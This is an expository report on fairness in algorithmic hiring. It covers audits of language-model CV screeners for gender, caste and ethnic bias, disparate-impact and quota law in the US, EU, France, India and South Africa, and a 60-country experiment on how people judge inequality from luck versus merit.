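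The researchers then varied the two kinds of cue separately on 300 CVs, using four models. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases, while the male name, title and pronouns detectably raised it in only four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, so deleting names would have left a good part of it in place.

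Identity and style can also interact. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models showed bias against tweets in African American Vernacular English when they rated the writers' traits, and naming the dialect made the bias worse for every model and trait. A test that varies only the name or only the wording would miss this interaction.

Transcripts also leave out accents, which audio models can detect. The evidence on accent bias is mildly reassuring for employers. *VIBE* (2026) reports a check with 24 speakers in which models showed less accent bias when reviewing job candidates than on any other task. The average score was 1.97, compared with 8.25 for giving advice.

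### Caste surnames and language skills on CVs

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested for caste bias with more recent models and many more names. They wrote CVs for 14 jobs in India, in fields from software to surgery, and made 80 versions of each, using surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (the official categories for Dalits and Adivasis) and a comparison set of other surnames. Four open-weight models scored each version out of 100. Like Rao and colleagues, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in scores overall.

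Individual scores sometimes differed widely, however. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same mid-level IT CV 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is from the protected group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. In a separate comparison, a cut-off of 73 best matched this model's own shortlisting decisions. An employer using that cut-off would have rejected Nadar and shortlisted Duraisamy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a surgeon's CV 30 under Rahul Damor, the protected surname, and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. In other cases, the CV with the protected surname scored higher.

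These examples aren't good evidence of caste bias, because the researchers picked them out after seeing the results. Eighty versions of a CV make 3,160 possible pairs, and some of those will differ a lot if the scores are erratic. Commercial hiring software can give identical CVs different scores. For Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, investigators submitted copies of the same CV to identical job listings on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Both gave inconsistent scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Auditors therefore need to score each CV several times under the same name before they can attribute a difference to a change of name.

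A finding of no caste effect could also mean either that a model treats castes equally or that it fails to recognise them from the names. How well names reveal caste depends on where in India they come from. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Google's Gemini correctly identified 93.3% of people from Scheduled Castes in the state of Bihar, where many surnames indicate caste. Names from Rajasthan carry fewer consistent markers, and *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) also reports this regional difference. Keita and colleagues checked for a similar problem by asking models to identify the groups in the study's CVs. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time.

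Ignorance of caste hierarchy is a less likely explanation. In *Sima AIunty* (2026), a test of AI matchmaking, nearly all the models gave their highest ratings to couples of the same caste. When the person seeking a partner was upper-caste, ratings fell as the candidate's caste went down from Brahmin to Dalit. The pattern also appeared in BharatGPT, a model trained on data from the region, so buying a local model won't necessarily solve the problem. But caste often matters openly in arranged marriage, and a model that follows the hierarchy there may not follow it when scoring a CV.

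A test in Singapore that used CVs without names provides clearer evidence of a problem. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CVs for real Singaporean job advertisements and made 4,000 versions of them. Each version added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, a CV might mention Mandarin and Hokkien, or Malay and volunteering at a mosque. None of the advertisements required a particular language.

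The researchers tested 18 models in two ways. In one test, a model chose between each version of a CV and the original. In the other, it scored every CV from 1 to 100. Chinese men had the best average rank in both tests. Indian applicants came last in the direct comparisons, and Malay women came last in the scoring. The models broadly agreed on this order, but the best and worst groups typically differed by only 6 to 7 percentage points in how often they won a comparison or got the top score for a job.

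Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity nearly perfectly when given all the added details, and did about as well when languages were the only detail left. In a further test where only the stated language varied, all four models tested selected the Chinese version most often. The models may have treated Mandarin as a useful business skill rather than penalized Malays, but a Malay applicant would lose out either way.

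Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, and they describe their results as a measure of the models' vulnerability, not of how much discrimination happens in Singapore. The same caution applies to the other audits. A developer may sell the same model in dozens of countries, and an audit can establish how the model treats certain inputs but not what people in any of those countries consider fair. Audits also don't show whether replacing the model with human recruiters would help. Roy and colleagues cite earlier field experiments that found discrimination by human recruiters in India's private sector.

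### Groups that nobody measured

A hiring algorithm can pass a perfect check on gender and still treat another group badly. Suppose that 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women apply for jobs in India, that 20 of each are Dalits, and that the employer selects the following numbers:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Selected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified Dalits | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 25% |
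| Other qualified applicants | 45 of 80 | 45 of 80 | 56% |
| All qualified applicants | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% |

The employer selects exactly half of the qualified people of each gender, which satisfies equal opportunity. An American-style check on race would find no disparity either, because it would put all the applicants in the same category. Yet a qualified Dalit has less than half the chance of being selected that any other qualified applicant has. More precise gender figures wouldn't reveal this disparity, because it is the same for men and women.

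Testers can check a hiring system for caste bias only if they think of caste. One legal researcher told Sambasivan and colleagues that privileged Indian engineers in Silicon Valley don't question the social structure they grew up in, and that their white colleagues don't understand caste well enough to spot obvious harms. Interviews with the people affected are a good way to fill such gaps. National laws are another starting point, and the groups they list differ by country.

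The employer then needs to know which applicants are Dalits. It could ask them, but some would reasonably worry about how a recruiter might use the answer. Public statistics wouldn't help much, because Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees said employment data broken down by group was often unavailable. An auditor could instead use software to guess caste from surnames, which would probably work quite well for applicants from Bihar and much less well for those from Rajasthan.

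## What national laws require of a hiring algorithm

New York City requires employers to compare a hiring algorithm's selection rates by race and sex, while France restricts the ethnic data needed to compare rates by race. South Africa sets numerical targets for the race and gender of a company's staff. An American employer who picked people by race to meet such a target could lose a discrimination case. So a company that hires in all these places can't apply the same fairness standard in each.

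Laws are also evidence of what a country considers fair, though imperfect evidence. Legislatures, courts and agencies each set part of the rules, and they may disagree with one another or with the public. (Whether obeying the law is enough to make a system fair is a separate question.)

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can break this law without intending to discriminate. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with performing the job well, and both disproportionately excluded black applicants. Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages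 one group more than others.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps, according to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. First, the applicant shows that a particular hiring practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

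Guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978 include a rule of thumb for how large a difference matters. It uses the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII. As the EEOC (2024) words the four-fifths rule in its regulations, federal agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact. Here are the ratios for the earlier example, in which 200 men and 100 women apply for 60 places:

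| Men selected | Women selected | Men's rate | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 25% | 10% | 0.40 (for women) |
| 42 | 18 | 21% | 18% | 0.86 (for women) |
| 40 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 36 | 24 | 18% | 24% | 0.75 (for men) |
| 30 | 30 | 15% | 30% | 0.50 (for men) |

The four-fifths rule is a loose version of demographic parity. Any selection with 18 to 23 women passes. Selecting 50 men and 10 women fails badly, even though it satisfies equal opportunity. Selecting equal numbers of men and women also fails, because it disadvantages men. To pass while hiring only qualified people, the employer would have to hire at least 18 of the 20 qualified women but no more than 42 of the 100 qualified men.

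The four-fifths rule is a guideline for deciding which cases deserve a closer look, and failing it doesn't make an employer liable. A difference too small to fail the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small. Suppose 20 men and 10 women apply for six jobs, and the employer hires five men and one woman. The women's hiring rate is 0.4 times the men's, but choosing six applicants at random would leave women with one job or none about a third of the time.

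Even with large numbers, an employer with a ratio of 0.4 can defend itself at the second step, because a screener that selects only qualified people, as in the example, is about as job-related as a screener can be. An applicant who proposes an alternative has to name a different practice, such as a different test. It isn't enough to say that 40 qualified men and 20 qualified women would have filled the places just as well, because choosing 20 women for being women would normally be intentional discrimination.

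The 1991 amendments also ban employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. This probably rules out the most direct engineering fix, a separate cut-off for each group, which Hardt and colleagues' method for achieving equal opportunity can involve.

The guidelines cover discrimination by race, sex and ethnic group but explicitly exclude age discrimination, which the Danish job seekers suspected most often. A screener could reject everyone over 50 and still pass the four-fifths rule, although a separate federal law covers age.

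### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. Under the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The employer must publish the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

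The rule sets no minimum ratio. One of its worked examples is a "culture fit" score with impact ratios of 0.58 for white candidates and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool, though an applicant might use them as evidence in a claim under another law.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median, which can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 60 applicants, 50 could be men and 10 could be women. The interview rates would then be 25% for men and 10% for women, a ratio of 0.4.

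The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the score and a recruiter's rating equal weight apparently needs no audit. The auditor may also omit the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data. This is partly sensible, because a single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. In the rule's CV-screening example, the 17 Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, and selecting one more of them would have raised it to about 0.90.

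### How quickly the American norm changed

In May 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how disparate-impact rules could apply to AI selection tools. An executive order of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), reversed federal policy by calling for the use of disparate-impact liability to be eliminated as far as possible. It directed all agencies to give enforcement of such liability low priority. The order argues that the law guarantees equal opportunity, not equal outcomes, and that the threat of lawsuits pushes employers into racial balancing.

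In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and called the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional. It relied partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. White candidates did better than others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that throwing them out was illegal discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

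The office concludes that disparate impact should matter only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination. It would presume that selection procedures are job-related, leaving only irrational or arbitrary ones open to challenge. Nearly any hiring algorithm could meet that standard. The office also objects that the existing guidelines are burdensome, since they list 34 "essential" requirements for documenting one common type of study of whether a test predicts job performance.

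Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older reading in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that AI can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. This argument is stronger for software than for a written exam. New Haven knew what was on its exam, but a model trained on past hires may pick up a pattern that is unrelated to the job and that nobody intended. A legal test focused on intent could easily miss it.

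The opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts, as CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* points out. Title VII still includes disparate impact, so applicants can still sue. The agencies, however, have been dismantling the rules around it:

- On 29 June 2026, the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, with effect from 6 July. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).
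- The federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the 1978 guidelines from its own hiring regulations.
- The EEOC plans to withdraw its interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines too. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The four-fifths rule apparently remained on the books in early December.
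- In December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting companies' figures on their workers' race and sex, as reported by Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*.

The changes have not been entirely consistent. In late June 2026, federal officials renewed approval for record-keeping under the 1978 guidelines until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association.

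The December vote could also complicate New York's audit, because the city's rule takes its categories from the federal report that the EEOC is abolishing. The city could write the categories into its own rule. Until it does, lawyers may argue about which groups an audit has to cover.

In 2023, an employer who aimed for an impact ratio of at least 0.8 was following a federal rule of thumb. In late 2026, if the same employer changed its software to improve a racial ratio, the Justice Department's lawyers would consider that intentional discrimination. Congress did not amend the statute in between, so the reversal reflects a change of administration more clearly than any change in what Americans think is fair.

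### The European Union and France

EU equality law has a version of disparate impact called indirect discrimination. A neutral-looking practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Directives from 2000 and 2006 apply this rule to hiring and cover race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. They don't set a threshold like the four-fifths rule.

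The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the software itself and classes hiring systems as high-risk. *A Survey on Human Resource Management Under the AI Act*, by Alboré, Castelnovo and colleagues, identifies fairness, explainability and human oversight as the Act's main ethical requirements. Developers must look for bias and reduce it, but the Act doesn't specify which fairness measure to use, so two developers could comply while using different ones.

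These duties won't apply to employment systems until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. Some other parts of the Act already apply. A ban on AI that infers emotions in the workplace, with exceptions for medical and safety uses, has been in force since February 2025 and affects some video-interview tools.

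Within the EU, France treats gender and ethnicity very differently. A 2011 law requires the boards of large companies to have at least 40% of each sex. In companies with at least 1,000 employees, a 2021 law requires at least 30% of each sex among senior executives and on management committees from March 2026, rising to 40% from March 2029. These quotas apply to the share of posts each sex holds, regardless of how many men and women applied, so they are closer to equal number than to demographic parity. The French survey respondents also leaned towards equal number, but the quotas don't cover ordinary recruitment like the sales job in that survey.

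If a 40% minimum did apply to the 60 places in the example, the employer would have to select at least 24 women, but only 20 are qualified. The men's impact ratio would also be 0.75, so a selection that just met the French-style quota would fail the American four-fifths rule.

French law makes it difficult even to count applicants by ethnicity. In 2007, the Constitutional Council ruled that studies measuring diversity may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic or racial origin. French data protection law also forbids processing data on ethnic origin, with some exceptions. Discrimination by origin is still illegal, but employers have far less information to detect it. Birthplace or nationality can sometimes stand in for ethnicity, but neither would identify a black applicant born in Paris to French parents.

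### India and South Africa

India's constitution allows the state to reserve public jobs for disadvantaged groups. For open national competitions, the central government reserves 15% of posts for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes, 27% for Other Backward Classes and 10% for poorer people outside these categories. An algorithm for such a competition would first have to fill the open posts on merit from all applicants. A Scheduled Caste candidate who qualifies for an open post under the ordinary standards takes it without using up a reserved one, so the quota is a minimum.

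Reservation generally applies only to the public sector. A private company in Bengaluru that buys a CV screener has no caste quota to meet, and India has no comprehensive law against caste discrimination by private employers. The experts whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed wanted to use reservations to make algorithms fair, but for most private hiring this would go beyond current law. The state of Haryana tried to extend quotas to private employers by reserving 75% of lower-paid jobs for local residents, but a high court struck the law down in 2023.

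South Africa's Employment Equity Act of 1998 applies to private companies. Its affirmative-action duties cover black people (including those the law calls Coloured and Indian), women and people with disabilities. Under amendments in force since January 2025, employers with at least 50 staff must plan towards numerical targets that the labour minister sets for each sector. The minister published targets for 18 sectors in April 2025. The Act distinguishes these targets from quotas. An employer may justify missing a target, for example because too few suitably qualified people were available. It may not completely bar anyone outside the protected groups from a job.

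The Act also bans psychological testing of employees and applicants unless the test is scientifically valid, fair to all employees and unbiased against any group. The ban could cover the games and personality models that some employers use for screening.

The Act also defines "suitably qualified" unusually broadly, including people who could learn to do the job within a reasonable time. A screener that filters by years of experience would apply a much narrower definition. Its developers could satisfy equal opportunity among applicants who meet that narrower definition while overlooking many who are qualified under the Act.

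### When one country's requirement is another's violation

A company that uses the same CV screener in New York and Paris normally needs the race or ethnicity of past applicants for its New York audit, but generally can't collect this information in Paris. It can satisfy both laws by auditing only its American applicants, but then it won't know whether the screener treats black applicants in Paris fairly. A good American result wouldn't show that it does, because the applicants, names and schools are different in Paris.

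A French developer entering the New York market can partly avoid the problem. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the city's rule allows the auditor to use test data, such as invented CVs. The auditor must explain where the test data came from and why historical data wasn't used. The exception no longer applies once employers in New York have accumulated enough historical data.

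The AI Act may eventually make such checks easier in France. The 2026 amendment extends the legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But it doesn't require employers to ask every applicant about ethnicity, and it doesn't obviously remove the French constitutional objection to classifying people that way.

Numerical targets create a sharper conflict. A South African employer below its target for black senior managers could set its software to favour black candidates among those who are suitably qualified. Under the Employment Equity Act, affirmative action consistent with the Act's purpose is not unfair discrimination. The same setting could violate Title VII in the United States.

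American law may still permit some preferences. Under two Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987, as ASE summarises them, a voluntary plan must address a clear imbalance in a traditionally segregated job category, be temporary and narrowly tailored, and avoid unnecessarily harming other employees. The EEOC's withdrawal of its guidelines didn't make such plans illegal, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*. But the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later rulings may have undermined the 1979 and 1987 decisions. An employer who copied a South African target into an American system would take a serious legal risk.

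Each law mainly governs jobs in its own country, so the company could use different settings in Johannesburg and New York. This is harder when a single shortlist is for a job that could be based in either city. The software might have to favour a candidate because of race if the job is in Johannesburg, but ignore race if it is in New York.

### Where law and public opinion differ

The American workers whom Morse and colleagues surveyed preferred algorithms that ignore race and gender, whereas New York's audit compares groups by both. The researchers had expected the blind approach to signal fairness less well than demographic parity or equal opportunity. The audit doesn't forbid a blind algorithm, but someone still has to collect data on race and gender. Applicants may find that suspicious unless the employer explains why it is asking.

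The 2025 executive order's "colorblind" language is closer to these workers' preferences. But they judged how an algorithm makes decisions, and nobody asked them whether a rejected applicant should be able to sue over its results. Someone could easily want both a blind algorithm and a legal remedy if it excludes qualified people.

American respondents in Sasaki and colleagues' survey leaned towards equal opportunity. A selection that satisfies equal opportunity can still fail the four-fifths rule, as the selection of 50 men and 10 women did.

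In Europe, public opinion on automation seems stricter than the law. Most Eurobarometer respondents considered it important to ban fully automated decisions at work. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects, with exceptions, including one for explicit consent, which an applicant who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

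## Why fairness judgments differ: a 60-country experiment and rival explanations

People who disagree about whether an employer should make up for unequal schooling may have different values, or they may disagree about whether schooling is unequal. Surveys about hiring mostly can't distinguish these cases. Economists have made more progress with a simpler question, how to divide money between two workers, because they could give people in 60 countries the same facts. Participants still disagreed a great deal, mainly over whether it is fair for one worker to earn more through luck. This disagreement about luck might help explain disagreement about hiring, but nobody has tested whether it does.

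### How the experiment worked

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 65,000 participants in countries that contain about 80% of the world's population. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in September 2026, but the fieldwork ran from July 2018 to March 2019, according to the public record of the study's design in the AEA RCT Registry (*Fairness Across the World*, 2019). Gallup interviewed representative samples of at least 1,000 people in each country, and more than 3,600 in China.

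Each participant made a decision about two real workers, whom the researchers had recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Both had done the same job, but one was due to receive $6 and the other nothing. (The researchers adjusted the amounts for local prices.) The participant could leave this as it was, reduce the gap or remove it, and the decision affected what the workers were paid. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions:

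| Condition | Why one worker had $6 | Possible final payments |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Won a lottery | $6 and $0; $4.50 and $1.50; $3 and $3 |
| Performance | Was more productive | $6 and $0; $4.50 and $1.50; $3 and $3 |
| Costly redistribution | Won a lottery | $6 and $0; $3.60 and $1.20; $2 and $2 |

In the costly condition, half of any money taken from the first worker disappeared, so paying both workers equally shrank the total from $6 to $4.

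If the workers end up with $x$ and $y$, the remaining inequality is

$$e = \frac{|x-y|}{x+y}$$

For two people, this is the same as the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 if one worker gets everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for equal pay. These values are the same in all three conditions, so any difference in the averages must come from people's choices.

*The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026) reports that participants left an average inequality of 0.366 when the gap came from luck and 0.678 when it came from performance. That is an increase of 85%. *Merit or luck?* (Mercer, 2026) reports that the cost of redistribution raised inequality by only 14%, or about 0.05. Telling participants that the better-paid worker had earned the money therefore had about six times as much effect as destroying a third of the money if they equalised the payments.

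People may still care about economic costs in general. The workers had already finished, so sharing the money couldn't discourage them from working, which is the cost opponents of redistribution usually have in mind.

### Three views of fairness

The researchers distinguish three views. Meritocrats accept inequality only when somebody has earned it. Egalitarians reject it even when it is earned, and libertarians accept it even when it comes from luck. These labels describe choices about $6, so a "libertarian" here doesn't necessarily want low taxes or a small state.

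No participant saw more than one condition, which means that the researchers couldn't classify anybody individually. They worked out each country's shares by comparing the groups, as Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, explain:

$$\text{egalitarian} = P(\text{equal pay} \mid \text{performance})$$

$$\text{libertarian} = P(\text{unequal pay} \mid \text{luck})$$

$$\text{meritocratic} = P(\text{unequal pay} \mid \text{performance}) - P(\text{unequal pay} \mid \text{luck})$$

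Because people were randomly assigned to the luck and performance conditions, the two groups should be much alike. If more people accept a gap in the performance group, the extra ones must be meritocrats, who care how the gap arose, so subtracting one acceptance rate from the other gives their share. Worldwide, about 37% accepted a gap caused by luck and about 73% accepted one caused by performance. That gives 37% libertarians, 37% meritocrats and 27% egalitarians, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

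The method assumes that nobody would let someone keep a lottery win but redistribute earned money. Some people might, for example because a lottery, unlike talent, gives everyone the same chance. If a share $r$ of a country's people think this way, the formulas overstate the shares of libertarians and egalitarians by $r$ each and understate the share of meritocrats by $r$. This share is probably small, but it may well differ between countries.

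### Differences between countries

Canada had the largest share of meritocrats, at 70%, followed by Australia with 68% and Italy with 65%. The largest libertarian shares were 71% in China, 64% in Vietnam and 63% in Uganda. Egalitarians were somewhat more common in poorer countries, but their share varied less.

In draft slides for the study, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) ranked all 60 countries by how much inequality participants left. In this table, 1 means the least inequality and 60 the most. The last column ranks countries by how much more inequality participants left when it came from performance than when it came from luck, from the smallest increase to the largest.

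| Country | After luck | After performance | Increase from luck to performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 57 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 | 60 |
| France | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Japan | 25 | 39 | 44 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 50 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 1 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 2 |

In both India and Bangladesh, participants accepted only slightly more inequality when it came from performance than when it came from luck, but for different reasons. Indian participants accepted a lot of inequality from luck, while Bangladeshi participants were the least willing of all to accept inequality from performance. Calling both countries "non-meritocratic" would hide this difference.

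Small differences in rank mean little. A country with 1,000 participants had about 330 in each condition, so its share of meritocrats has a margin of error of roughly five to eight points, and Canada and Italy could easily have equal shares. The ranks could also have changed slightly between the draft and the published article.

Meritocratic views are most common in the West, but Western and non-Western countries overlap. Participants in Jordan and Egypt accepted less inequality from luck than those in Australia or France, while Spain ranked 46th and Czechia 54th. Across the 60 countries, the correlation between the share of meritocrats and the logarithm of national income per person was 0.62, so income statistically accounts for about 38% of the variance between countries in that share.

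The United States only partly fits its reputation as a meritocracy. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found similar shares of meritocrats there and in Norway. The countries differed mainly in that the United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. As Almås and colleagues point out, critics of American "meritocracy" may therefore often be describing a tolerance of inequality caused by luck.

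### Differences within countries

Even within Canada or China, the most united countries, two people picked at random would hold different views between 41% and 47% of the time, based on the published shares. For two people picked from the whole sample, the figure would be about 66%. Knowing someone's country therefore helps in guessing their view, but the guess will often be wrong.

Gender, age and education explain even less of the difference. In the draft results, women left 0.013 less inequality than men, while changing the cause of the gap from luck to performance shifted the average by 0.26. Sasaki and colleagues' survey on fairness measures similarly found that country mattered but gender hardly did.

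Groups within a country can also differ a lot in their views of fairness. Preuss and Reyes (2025) ran a similar experiment with MBA students at an Ivy League university. The students left much more inequality in place than the average American, whether it came from luck or merit, and they responded far more strongly to the cost of redistribution. They were also less likely to be strict meritocrats. People with MBAs are more likely than most to manage a company that buys hiring software, so the person who approves a system may have quite different views from the applicants, even if they all grew up in the same country.

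The effect of education also varies by country. Barr and Miller (2019), in *The effect of education, income inequality and merit on inequality acceptance*, note that in the earlier American and Norwegian data, highly educated Americans accepted significantly more inequality than less educated ones. In Norway the difference was in the opposite direction and was not significant. A survey of graduates alone would therefore overstate the difference between the two countries.

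### Whether China's result reflects its values

The Chinese result is the most extreme, but there is a good argument that it is misleading. Every participant started from a split that gave one worker all the money. Anyone reluctant to interfere would leave the money where it was, and the formulas would count them as libertarian.

Belguise, Huang and Mo (2023), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, tested this on students at elite universities in China and France. For half of the students, the winner started with 12 units of money and the loser with none; for the other half, the split was seven and five. Chinese students kept the starting split more often than French students in both versions.

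This rules out a simple taste for large gaps, since people with that taste should have moved money to the winner when the split was 7–5. It doesn't rule out libertarianism, because someone who thinks any outcome of a fair lottery is fine would also keep both splits. But Chinese students were more likely to change 12–0 than 7–5, and a strict libertarian would treat the two the same. Children of farmers and workers kept the starting split more often than children of managers and business owners. Belguise and colleagues take this as a sign that some students didn't feel entitled to make such decisions.

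Another of their findings is weaker than it looks. Among students who changed the starting split, Chinese students did distinguish luck from merit, and when the split was 12–0 they gave the loser about as much as the French students did. But excluding everyone who kept the starting split removes libertarians as well as students who were merely reluctant to change it, so the remaining students were bound to look less libertarian.

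Surveys give mixed support to the idea that Chinese people consider inequality from luck unfair but don't like to interfere. *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) reports that Chinese respondents, compared with those in the United States and Germany, called hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck, but their support for government redistribution was about as high as Germany's. Another survey, reported by Science Norway, classed 20% of Chinese respondents as libertarians, far below the experiment's 71%. But in that survey "libertarian" meant thinking that the government should not redistribute income at all, which is a much stronger position than leaving $6 with a lottery winner.

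However, Chen, Huang and Mo (2021) found that prompting a representative Chinese sample to think about people getting rich without merit reduced support for redistribution. That is odd if most people in China object to inequality caused by luck. Reluctance to interfere with somebody's pay can't easily explain the result either, because the participants were only answering survey questions.

The word "luck" may also mean different things to different people. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers behind the 60-country experiment, says in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that in some cultures there is no such thing as luck and everything happens for a reason. Participants in the luck condition who believe the lottery winner was meant to win don't see the inequality as a result of luck. This is a problem of measurement equivalence, which a sample of 65,000 participants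 doesn't solve.

The experiment separates values from beliefs about the facts much better than most surveys do, but not perfectly. Its results in China probably reflect a mixture of accepting luck and not wanting to interfere.

### What this could imply for hiring

Qualifications depend partly on schooling and family, which nobody chooses. People who think inequality caused by luck is unfair therefore have more reason than people who accept it to want employers to correct for unequal base rates. No study discussed here has tested this inference.

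Take the earlier example, in which 50% of 200 men and 20% of 100 women are qualified for 60 places. Let $u$ be the share of this 30-point gap that somebody blames on bad luck, such as worse schools for girls. Without the bad luck, the women's base rate would have been

$$b_w^* = b_w + u\,(b_m - b_w)$$

Suppose the person wants to divide the places according to how many men and women *would* have been qualified. The number of women selected is then

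$$60 \times \frac{100\,b_w^*}{200\,b_m + 100\,b_w^*}$$

| Share of the gap blamed on luck ($u$) | Women's adjusted base rate | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 44 | 16 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 20 |

The top row is equal opportunity and the bottom row is demographic parity. A meritocrat could choose any row, depending on how much of the gap they think is due to luck. Someone who accepts gaps caused by luck would choose the top row regardless. On this account, two meritocrats who disagree about which fairness measure to use might disagree about how much of the gap is due to luck in schooling.

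The most serious of several reasons to doubt that people think this way is that the experiment's lottery happened after the work, while luck in schooling affects how good somebody is at the work. Participants in the performance condition didn't learn why one worker was more productive. It could have been a better education or a faster computer, yet 73% of them accepted the gap. Many people may treat present ability as merit wherever it came from. Belguise and colleagues did include scenarios with unequal opportunities, and Chinese and French students reacted to them to a similar extent, so at least some people consider what caused the performance, although these participants were dividing money rather than judging hiring decisions.

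Jobs are also harder to share than money. An employer can't give part of a job to the man it rejects, and the women who benefit from a correction may not be the ones who had bad luck. A woman from an excellent school might take the place of a man from a terrible one. Accepting luck also doesn't mean accepting discrimination. Almås and colleagues define libertarians as people who accept inequality when the procedure is fair, and a manager who gives men all the best customers isn't following a fair procedure.

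Uncertainty might push meritocrats towards equality. *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour*, which includes surveys of the American and Norwegian public, finds that most meritocrats lean towards equal shares when they can't tell whether somebody performed badly or was just unlucky. Employers are nearly always in this position, since a CV shows what a person has done but rarely what held them back. A meritocrat with no firm opinion about $u$ might therefore prefer demographic parity as a precaution.

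The four-country survey on fairness measures only partly fits the inference. French participants accepted luck less than Japanese or American participants did, and Chinese participants accepted it most, so France should have been keenest on correcting for base rates and China least keen. France did lean away from equal opportunity, which Japan and the United States favoured. But it leaned towards equal number, which would mean hiring 30 women, and correcting for bad luck never justifies hiring more than 20 in the table above. In China, where support for equal opportunity should have been strongest, the most popular measure changed with the scenario.

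Egalitarianism explains the French result somewhat better. French and American participants drew a similar distinction between luck and performance, but the French left much less inequality in place when it came from performance (France ranked 17th and the United States 57th). People who prefer equal pay for unequal work may also favor hiring equal numbers from unequal groups. But China ranked 58th on the same measure, next to the United States, and its respondents answered differently from Americans. With only four countries and three rankings, it is easy to find an explanation that fits most of the countries.

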